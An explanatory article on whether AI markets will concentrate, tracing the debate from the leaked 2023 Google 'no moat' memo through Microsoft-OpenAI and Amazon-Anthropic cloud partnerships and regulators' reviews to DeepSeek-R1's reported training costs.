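# The AI market concentration debate from the "no moat" memo to DeepSeek and the compute race

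## The 2023 Google memo and its claim that no AI lab had a moat

The debate over market concentration in artificial intelligence is about whether a few firms will control the most advanced AI systems and collect most of the profit from them. It centres on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can change the model or run it to answer requests, which is called inference. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the code and training data are public.

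The AI industry has several layers: chips, the cloud data centres that rent them out, models, and the applications people use. Concentration can differ between layers. The dispute that began in 2023 was about whether any model developer had a moat, a lasting advantage that protects a firm's profits from competitors. The investor Warren Buffett set out the idea in 1999. A moat can consist of lower costs from size, patents, a high cost of entry or a strong brand, as Daniel explained in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (2023). Where no firm has a moat, the market tends towards commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable, buyers choose on price, and margins shrink.

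### An engineer's advice to Google

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted a document on an internal system, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat in AI and that freely available models would overtake both. Colleagues shared it thousands of times over the following weeks, according to an unnamed person cited by Love, Metz and Alba in *‘We have no secret sauce’* (2023). An anonymous user put a copy on a public Discord server, and on 4 May the research and consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it.

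Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warned in a preface that the text was the opinion of one Google employee and not of the company. They wrote that they disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked, and promised their own views in a separate piece for SemiAnalysis subscribers. The published text lists an event of 15 April, so someone probably added to it after it was first posted. It was popular with programmers. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, described it the same day as the most interesting thing about language models to appear in some time.

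### From a leak to a business forecast

Sernau's argument starts with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, or weights, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but by 3 March someone had leaked them. Meta had not tuned LLaMA to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but outsiders could now do so by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on a small set of examples. On 13 March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions. The programmer Eric Wang showed how to do the same tuning within hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. By 18 March Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor by storing each weight in only four bits. Sernau concluded that the barrier to entry had dropped to "one person, an evening,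 and a beefy laptop".

Hobbyists and universities published improvements within days, and others built on them. Sernau expected a small model that many people constantly revised to overtake a giant one that its owner could rarely afford to retrain, so he saw Google's largest models as a handicap. He argued that secrecy would not protect Google, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free, unrestricted one came close in quality. He concluded that Google should publish the weights of some of its small models and try to lead the open-source community, much as it had with Chrome and Android.

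Staff departures support Sernau's conclusion less than he thought. A researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI takes Google's methods to a firm that has the chips to use them. Such moves keep a few large labs level with one another but do much less for someone working on a laptop.

The last step also has a gap, because Sernau's "open source" included models that businesses had no right to use, since Meta's licence ruled out commercial use of LLaMA. Sernau knew this, and answered that individuals would not wait for permission and could circulate their changes separately from Meta's weights. That may be true of hobbyists, but a company that wanted to stop paying Google or OpenAI still needed a licence for commercial use.

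### Low-rank adaptation

The technique behind the laptop claim is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) while working at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the data passing through. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrix *W* and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*:

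*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. The rank of the correction is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. At rank 8, a setting that appears in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), *B* has 4,096 × 8 entries and *A* has 8 × 4,096. That leaves 65,536 numbers to train, 1/256 as many as in *W*. Multiplying *B* by *A* still gives a table the size of *W*, but every row in it is a weighted sum of the eight rows of *A*.

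The method works if a change of this simple kind is enough to adapt a model to a new task. Hu and colleagues found that it usually was. LoRA roughly matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried, including OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Adding *BA* to *W* after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

For GPT-3, the file that stores each adapted version shrank about 10,000-fold, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory and time fell by much less because every example still has to pass through the whole frozen model. Memory use fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran about 25% faster. Using the 35-megabyte file also requires the original 350-gigabyte model.

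Sernau placed great importance on stacking updates. One contributor's update for following instructions could be added to another's for reasoning, and the sum could have a higher rank than any single update. This is mathematically correct, and in principle 512 updates of rank 8 could add up to an unrestricted change in a matrix 4,096 wide. But only experiments can show whether the separate improvements survive being added together, and Sernau offered no measurements of this.

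### Three chatbots against ChatGPT

Sernau relied mainly on three comparisons to claim that free models had nearly caught up. One came from LMSYS, a group of students and professors at Berkeley and other universities. The group made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the training cost about $300. The group then had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, grade both models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT scored 693, which put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's total. But Vicuna's total rose to 704 when GPT-4 graded it alongside Alpaca, a weaker model, so its score depended on which model it was compared with. LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific", and Sernau also called the method suspect.

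Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), another Berkeley group, put the cost of training their model at under $100 in *Koala*. About 100 paid raters compared Koala's answers with ChatGPT's on 180 real user queries, without knowing which model had written which. In more than half the cases, they preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau's heading for this result, "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference", overstates it. Because that figure includes ties, ChatGPT may still have won clearly more often than it lost. The group had also removed coding questions, because the raters could not reliably check the answers, and warned that Koala stated falsehoods with great confidence.

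The closest result came from Open Assistant, a chatbot project that trained on data from more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reported that in 5,889 comparisons, excluding ties, users preferred its answers 48.3% of the time and those of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, 51.7%. Sernau listed the project under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and said its model was at ChatGPT's level. But the model in the test had learned only from example conversations, and the team was still working on its RLHF versions. *OpenAssistant*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, put the preference at about 40% when a few outlying prompts were excluded. It attributed part of the remaining preference to the model answering prompts that ChatGPT refused.

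A better test appeared six days after SemiAnalysis published the memo. On LMSYS's website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and voted for the better answer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) converted 13,000 votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-3.5-turbo was rated 1155. The last column below applies the standard Elo formula to the gap between each model's rating and GPT-3.5-turbo's.

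| Model | Makers' own comparison with ChatGPT | Arena rating | Implied win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92% of ChatGPT's points | 1083 | 40% |
| Koala-13B | Preferred or tied in over half of cases | 1022 | 32% |
| Open Assistant (Pythia-12B) | Preferred in 48.3% of comparisons, without ties | 928 | 21% |

Vicuna did fairly well in this comparison for a $300 project, and Open Assistant did badly. GPT-4 was further ahead still, with a rating of 1274, and beat Vicuna in 82% of the matches that had a winner. LMSYS had built Vicuna and had no motive to understate its performance, yet it reported a "substantial gap" between the proprietary models and the rest, while noting that the free models were generally much smaller. Vicuna and Koala were also licensed for non-commercial use only. The best model on the list that a business could freely adopt, RWKV-4-Raven-14B,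 had a rating of 989.

### The bill that Meta had already paid

The $100 and $300 figures cover only fine-tuning. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, had already made this point by the beginning of April. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), he credited much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA, called the base model "still a key bottleneck" and did not expect the project to change the dynamics between companies.

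The small sums excluded the cost of developing the underlying LLaMA models, which can be roughly estimated from published figures. Vicuna's training took eight of Nvidia's A100 chips one day, or 192 chip-hours, at a discounted rate of about $1.56 each. LMSYS listed 135,000 chip-hours for training the LLaMA model Vicuna was built on, about 700 times as many, which would cost about $210,000 at the same rate. *LLaMA* (2023) estimates that developing the whole family of models took 2,048 A100s about five months. That is roughly 7.4 million chip-hours, or $11.5 million at the same rate, excluding salaries.

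Sernau had written that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. By this estimate, Meta spent about as much as Google, so Sernau was comparing the cost of fine-tuning an existing model with the cost of training a whole one.

The cheap chatbots also relied on OpenAI. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) reported that its 52,000 training examples cost under $500 because an OpenAI model had written them, and Vicuna and Koala learned from ChatGPT's answers. Sernau pointed to Cerebras, which had released models trained from scratch in late March, as a way to avoid depending on Meta. But Cerebras is an AI chip maker, so the free models would still need a company to keep paying for computing power if they were to keep up. Meta continued to do so, using 3.3 million chip-hours to train the successor that it released in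 July. *Llama 2* (2023) pointed out that other companies would not have to bear that cost again. Later that year, the researchers Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek responded to the memo by stressing how strongly the cost of the most capable models favours a few large developers.

### Style without knowledge

Within weeks of the leak, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined how far outsiders could get by copying ChatGPT's answers. Their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, cited the memo as an example of the view they meant to test. Several of them had built Koala, and Google supplied part of their computing power through a research programme.

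"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (word fragments) of imitation data. Most of this data was ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, a stronger result than Koala's.

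Then the team ran tests with checkable answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before any imitation training and 15 after it. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models did not improve on coding or general-knowledge benchmarks either, and adding more imitation data did not help, but using a larger base model did. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's, and they used lists about as often as ChatGPT did. In one example, an imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Raters without expertise, or without time to check, missed such errors. This casts doubt on Koala's figure and on the memo's stacking argument, since more training on conversation had made the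 model worse at facts.

Copying ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. When the team trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies with a large lead in data, computing power or algorithms were best placed to keep an advantage. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own private data is more exposed, because a rival with an equally good base model can copy the result cheaply. Sernau was therefore partly right, since fine-tuning alone gave a company little protection from competitors.

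The study acknowledges that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, and that the experiments covered only simple imitation methods on fairly weak base models. It does not show how much imitation can help a developer whose base model is already strong, a question that later arose with DeepSeek and other open-weight developers.

### Google's reply, and the forecast about Meta

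Google did not comment on the memo's content when it came out. Roth's *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real* reports a July 2023 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. He cited Google and DeepMind's record of producing breakthroughs, which he expected to continue over the next decade. He was defending the prospects of his own business, and he did not address prices or free alternatives. Still, his reply points to a possibility Sernau had passed over, that a lab whose secrets may leak within months can stay ahead by finding new ones, provided that it earns enough in the meantime to pay for the next.

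Sernau wrote that the "one clear winner" was Meta, because outsiders were improving models built on its architecture and nothing stopped Meta from putting their work into its own products. This is slightly at odds with the memo's title, since control of the platform that everyone else builds on is itself a kind of moat, and Sernau said that its value "cannot be overstated". Meta was well placed to seek that control because it earned its money from advertising and had little income from selling access to models, which free weights could undercut. But the forecast depended on outsiders continuing to build on Meta's models, and they could switch from LLaMA once another developer published better weights.

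## 2023 and 2024: fears that Microsoft and OpenAI would dominate

When Sernau's memo leaked in May 2023, OpenAI had the strongest model and the best-known chatbot, and Microsoft was its main investor and exclusive cloud provider. Unlike Sernau, some economists and competition regulators feared that a few companies, led by Microsoft and OpenAI, would control frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time.

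### The economic case for a few winners

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, called the memo a "fulcrum" of the public debate but disagreed with its conclusion about frontier models. They wrote for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that discloses funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. Despite this funding, they suggested that governments might have to regulate the leading developers like public utilities.

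Their argument starts with costs. A developer has to pay for chips, data and staff before it can sell anything, and Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Answering one more request then costs very little. The average cost of each unit sold is

average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

where *F* is the fixed cost of training, *q* is the number of units sold and *c* is the cost of running the model for one more unit. Suppose that a unit is a million tokens, *F* is $100 million and *c* is $1. These figures are only illustrative, but they are not absurd for the time: in June 2023 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens of output from the model behind ChatGPT. The last column shows what happens if training costs a hundred times as much.

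| Units sold | Average cost if *F* = $100 million | Average cost if *F* = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $11.00 | $1,001.00 |
| 1 billion | $1.10 | $11.00 |
| 10 billion | $1.01 | $2.00 |

With the cheaper model and a price of $2, a company that sells 10 million units loses $90 million, while one that sells a billion makes $900 million. The larger company can spend that profit on training a better model. It could also cut its price to $1.20 and still make a profit, while its small rival would lose even more per unit.

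The advantage shrinks among large firms, however. If training costs $100 million, a firm that sells ten billion units has an average cost only nine cents lower than a firm that sells one billion. High fixed costs therefore shut out small sellers but leave room for several big ones, unless training costs keep growing.

Vipra and Korinek expected the cost of training large models to grow. They cited research finding that the computing required doubled about every ten months, and a projection that by 2036 the computing for a single model would cost more than the annual output of the US economy. The projection is stronger evidence that this growth would have to slow than that only one firm could afford to keep up.

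They concluded that frontier models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Having several firms each train a large model for the same tasks duplicates the cost. In practice, they expected one or a few leading producers with the power to overcharge.

Economies of scope strengthen the argument. The same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in code, so a developer can spread one training bill over many industries. Vipra and Korinek also pointed to three scarce inputs:

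- **Compute**, or computing power, was expensive and in short supply, and the industry that makes the chips was itself highly concentrated.
- **Data** favoured the large technology companies, which hold vast private collections of emails, searches, documents and videos. One estimate had developers running out of professionally edited public text by 2024.
- **Talent** was scarce at the frontier, where a newcomer would often have to hire people away from the leaders and pay them more to join a weaker company.

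They thought network effects were relatively minor, meaning the way a product improves as more people use it. Conversations with users can help train a chatbot, but they thought this mattered much less than the cost of training.

Some of Vipra and Korinek's evidence for market power was weak. Microsoft and Google both priced AI assistants for office software at $30 per user per month, which they called a possible sign of an emerging duopoly, but competing firms often match each other's prices too.

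By contrast, Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, because these models are smaller, they can run on older, more plentiful chips, and many more engineers know how to build them. They saw only a limited role for competition policy in this part of the market. A few dominant firms might set the price of the best models while other firms competed for customers who didn't need them.

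The cost formula also shows where Vipra and Korinek disagreed with Sernau. A company that downloads an open-weight model pays none of *F*, so its average cost is close to *c* however little it sells. If the free model is good enough, the owner of a frontier model cannot charge much more than *c* either, and may never recover its training costs. Vipra and Korinek accepted that open models reduced the danger of concentration. But they found these models less capable than the leading closed ones, and cited the Berkeley study of imitation models against Sernau's claim that small models could catch up by copying. The remaining dispute was over how long the gap would last and how many customers would pay for the more capable models.

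### How the partnerships worked

The formula uses the same *c* for every firm, but a developer that rents its chips pays for the cloud provider's profit as well as the cost of running them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, had its own data centres on the scale it needed. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of models then in training at close to $1 billion, and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. He had an interest in the claim, because Anthropic depended on investors who believed such sums were necessary, but if he was right, the company needed a very rich backer.

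In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff described the partnerships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums below come from public reporting that the staff collected.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
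|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

In return for their investments, the cloud companies received equity or rights to profits, plus a share of revenue. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion.

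The developers also had to spend much of the money with their investors, and the FTC staff called this circular spending. For example, Anthropic's September 2023 contract reportedly required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The table's figure for Amazon excludes any commitment attached to Amazon's second $4 billion investment.

Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on that company's cloud services. If the company spends $2.4 billion on chips, power and buildings to provide those services, it gets its $4 billion back as revenue and owns a stake that cost it $2.4 billion. If the developer fails, the company can rent the machines to someone else, as one of the cloud companies noted in an internal document. Another had said publicly that its investment and cloud contract were separate decisions, but FTC staff found documents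 at more than one company that linked the two.

Circular spending makes an investment less risky and increases the investor's cloud sales. But the investor still has to pay to provide the computing, and during a shortage it also gives up the money it could have made by selling the same capacity to other customers.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had the most restrictive publicly known terms of the three. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and in 2020 it announced a supercomputer built only for OpenAI's use. It also held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. In at least one of the three partnerships, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The staff withheld many names to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a term belongs to.

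In return, the developers received benefits including discounted computing, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. They also helped design their partners' AI chips, which could make future training cheaper. Some of the discounts were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, though the staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated privately.

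### The warnings and the dissent

In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA had begun its work out of curiosity and now had "real concerns".

The CMA described three linked risks. Firms that control compute, data or talent could restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition. Firms with strong positions in apps and platforms could steer customers towards their own choice of model. Partnerships among the main players could strengthen those firms' existing market power.

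The number of partnerships does not show how serious these risks were, because a large technology company that finances a new developer may be buying off a future rival or funding a challenger to another large company. The CMA recognised that such deals can help competition.

The FTC staff had better access to the contracts and named three areas to watch. The first was access to inputs, because a cloud company with a stake in one developer might withhold computing power from that developer's rivals. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity, and some developers reported waiting months for chips. These accounts are evidence of a shortage, but the staff did not show that the partnerships had caused it. The staff also asked whether a few firms would end up with the scarce engineers. Microsoft, Google and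 Amazon had each recently hired the head of an AI start-up as part of a larger deal with the start-up.

The second area was the difficulty of switching clouds. Spending commitments, exclusivity clauses and technical dependence can all keep a developer from leaving. Amazon and Google offered their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that had adapted its software to those chips would have to rewrite part of it to move elsewhere. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's Azure cloud in December 2020, 17 months after their partnership began.

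The third concern was access to sensitive information. All three cloud companies were developing models that could compete with their partners', and some could see a partner's revenue, customer numbers and training methods. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive.

The staff studied three partnerships using documents from the five companies involved, and had no evidence from those companies' rivals or customers. They wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, took no position on whether anyone had broken the law, and did not assess the partnerships' effect on competition.

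Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought the report should have left out the three areas because of these limits. Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the FTC's chairman three days later, voted to publish the factual findings. His colleague Melissa Holyoak, who joined his statement, did too. He called the forecasts speculation and advised readers to skip them or treat them with "tremendous skepticism". He also suggested that AI might be the most significant challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant.

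Ferguson was right that the staff could not infer the industry's future from five companies' files. But the contract terms were facts, and it was reasonable to ask what incentives they gave each side. His own suggestion that AI might unseat the incumbents was also a forecast, and he offered no evidence for it. He still wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to blunt a competitive threat.

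The merger reviews in Europe ended without action. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so the EU's merger rules did not apply. In March 2025 the CMA also concluded that it had no grounds for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. Both decisions were about jurisdiction and did not settle whether the exclusivity terms harmed competition. In the United States, the FTC opened a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that covered its cloud and software licensing as well as AI.

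### How OpenAI's exclusivity ended

Exclusivity helped Microsoft for several years. Azure was the only public cloud that offered OpenAI's most capable models directly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and this drew business customers in 2023 and 2024. The arrangement was close to the CMA's second risk, although customers could still buy competing models elsewhere.

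The two companies then dismantled the arrangement in stages. In January 2025 they dropped the clause that made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider, but kept restrictions on the programming interface developers use to access OpenAI's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). They signed a new agreement in October 2025, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon promised OpenAI an investment of as much as $50 billion in February 2026, and the two companies enlarged an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services.

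Microsoft and OpenAI ended their remaining exclusivity on 27 April 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others too. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. The rate is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products normally appear there first.

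The fear of lock-in was partly right. OpenAI depended on one cloud provider, Microsoft, for more than five years, and in April 2026 its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, was still complaining that the partnership limited its reach among businesses, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. But the two companies eventually ended the lock-in by renegotiating, without a regulator's order. It surely helped OpenAI that Amazon, another cloud giant, had offered nearly four times the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed in total.

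The FTC staff's figure of $13.75 billion for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI included money promised but not yet paid. Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion by the end of 2025 and held about 27% of OpenAI, according to a summary of its accounts in Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026 January 2026* (2026).

By then far more money was flowing from OpenAI to Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 70% of its AI revenue. The payments covered computing power, model development costs and the revenue share. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of the company's total revenue in the following quarter alone.

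In one year OpenAI paid Microsoft about twice what Microsoft had invested in it since 2019, so most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors rather than from Microsoft. Microsoft has in turn become dependent on OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of future business, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of that, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*. If OpenAI cannot pay, Microsoft will have to find other customers for a large number of chips.

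The FTC staff's concern about sensitive information has held up better. In spring 2026 Microsoft told investors that it was selling its own MAI models to business customers and "innovating on OpenAI IP" to reduce its costs. Sweezy (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that the new terms leave Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI at the frontier. OpenAI's technology helped its partner become a rival, much as the staff had suggested. This may benefit customers by giving them another supplier, though that supplier is one of the world's largest technology companies.

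The CMA also appears to have been right that a few firms hold stakes throughout the industry. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that stake in one quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they sell computing to both. They therefore profit if either developer succeeds, even though the two developers compete for customers.

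The Decoder also reports that Microsoft itself has begun to warn that a few proprietary models could capture the value of entire industries, and to promote open-weight models. Microsoft has a commercial reason to do so, because cheaper models would reduce its dependence on OpenAI and customers would still need a cloud to run them on.

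## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the claim that models had become a commodity

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with a much stronger claim to rival OpenAI's models than the chatbots in Sernau's memo had. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model itself, and it published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI had announced its own reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier, and DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par" with o1's.

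The table shows some of the scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, along with the prices the two companies charged.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |
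| Price per million output tokens | $60 | $2.19 |

The paper has 11 scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. Two of those six come from the same programming contests, so the result was close to a tie. However, DeepSeek chose the tests, and the research institute Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better overall. The price difference was much larger, with R1 about 27 times cheaper for both input and output. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI* gives input prices of $15 per million tokens for o1 and $0.55 for R1.

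A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history and more than twice the previous record, according to The Edge Singapore. Shares in other companies that had gained from the AI boom also fell, including the chip company Broadcom by over 19% and the power company Vistra by more than a quarter (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

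These investors seem to have feared that AI would need fewer chips and less electricity. Commoditization is a different worry because it threatens the companies that sell models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Cheaper models could even increase chip sales if people used them much more. *DeepSeek* (Nusca, 2025) made this argument, known as the Jevons paradox, the next day.

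### What the $6 million covered

Much of the alarm came from reports that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, the base model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's extra training only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. The two stages together cost about $5.9 million.

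V3 was cheap to train partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, and using all of them would have taken about 18 times as much arithmetic.

The second stage was cheap because V3 was already good. DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program checked whether each was correct. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to how its reward *r* compared with the rest of its group:

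*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers out of 16 are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about which are better, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. In R1-Zero, an early version, accuracy on the AIME mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

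Epoch AI checked whether the V3 figure was plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each token of data:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, so the main training run would have taken about 610,000 chip-hours at full speed. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million, which means its chips ran at about 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI found this unimpressive and concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used different formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, which outsiders cannot verify. Epoch AI guessed that the R1 stage cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later disclosed.

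The $5.9 million is probably an honest figure for the final training, but it leaves out most of what it costs to run an AI developer. The V3 report itself excludes earlier research and test runs, and salaries are also left out. DeepSeek mostly used its own data centres, so the $2 rent is only an accounting convention. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for reasons like these, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

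Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it.

The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of R1 either, because the same chips also served High-Flyer's trading, DeepSeek's users and other research. The V3 run used 2,048 of them, about 4%, for less than two months. Repeating DeepSeek's published method would cost closer to the smaller figure, but a company trying to invent the next method would need to spend closer to $1.6 billion.

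### Amodei's reply

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* accepted the $6 million figure but denied that it changed the economics of AI. Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote mainly to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would also hold back Chinese rivals.

He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote the essay in late January 2025. By his estimate, an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which would halve the expected cost again. Training V3 for as little as an eighth of Sonnet's cost would therefore have been "on trend".

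The arithmetic works, since eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, but it depends on the assumed rate of fourfold a year. The only published estimate Amodei cited from his own team, from 2020, was 1.68-fold a year, for better algorithms alone. At that rate V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, so an eightfold saving would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, and Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of fourfold a year, so he may well have been right.

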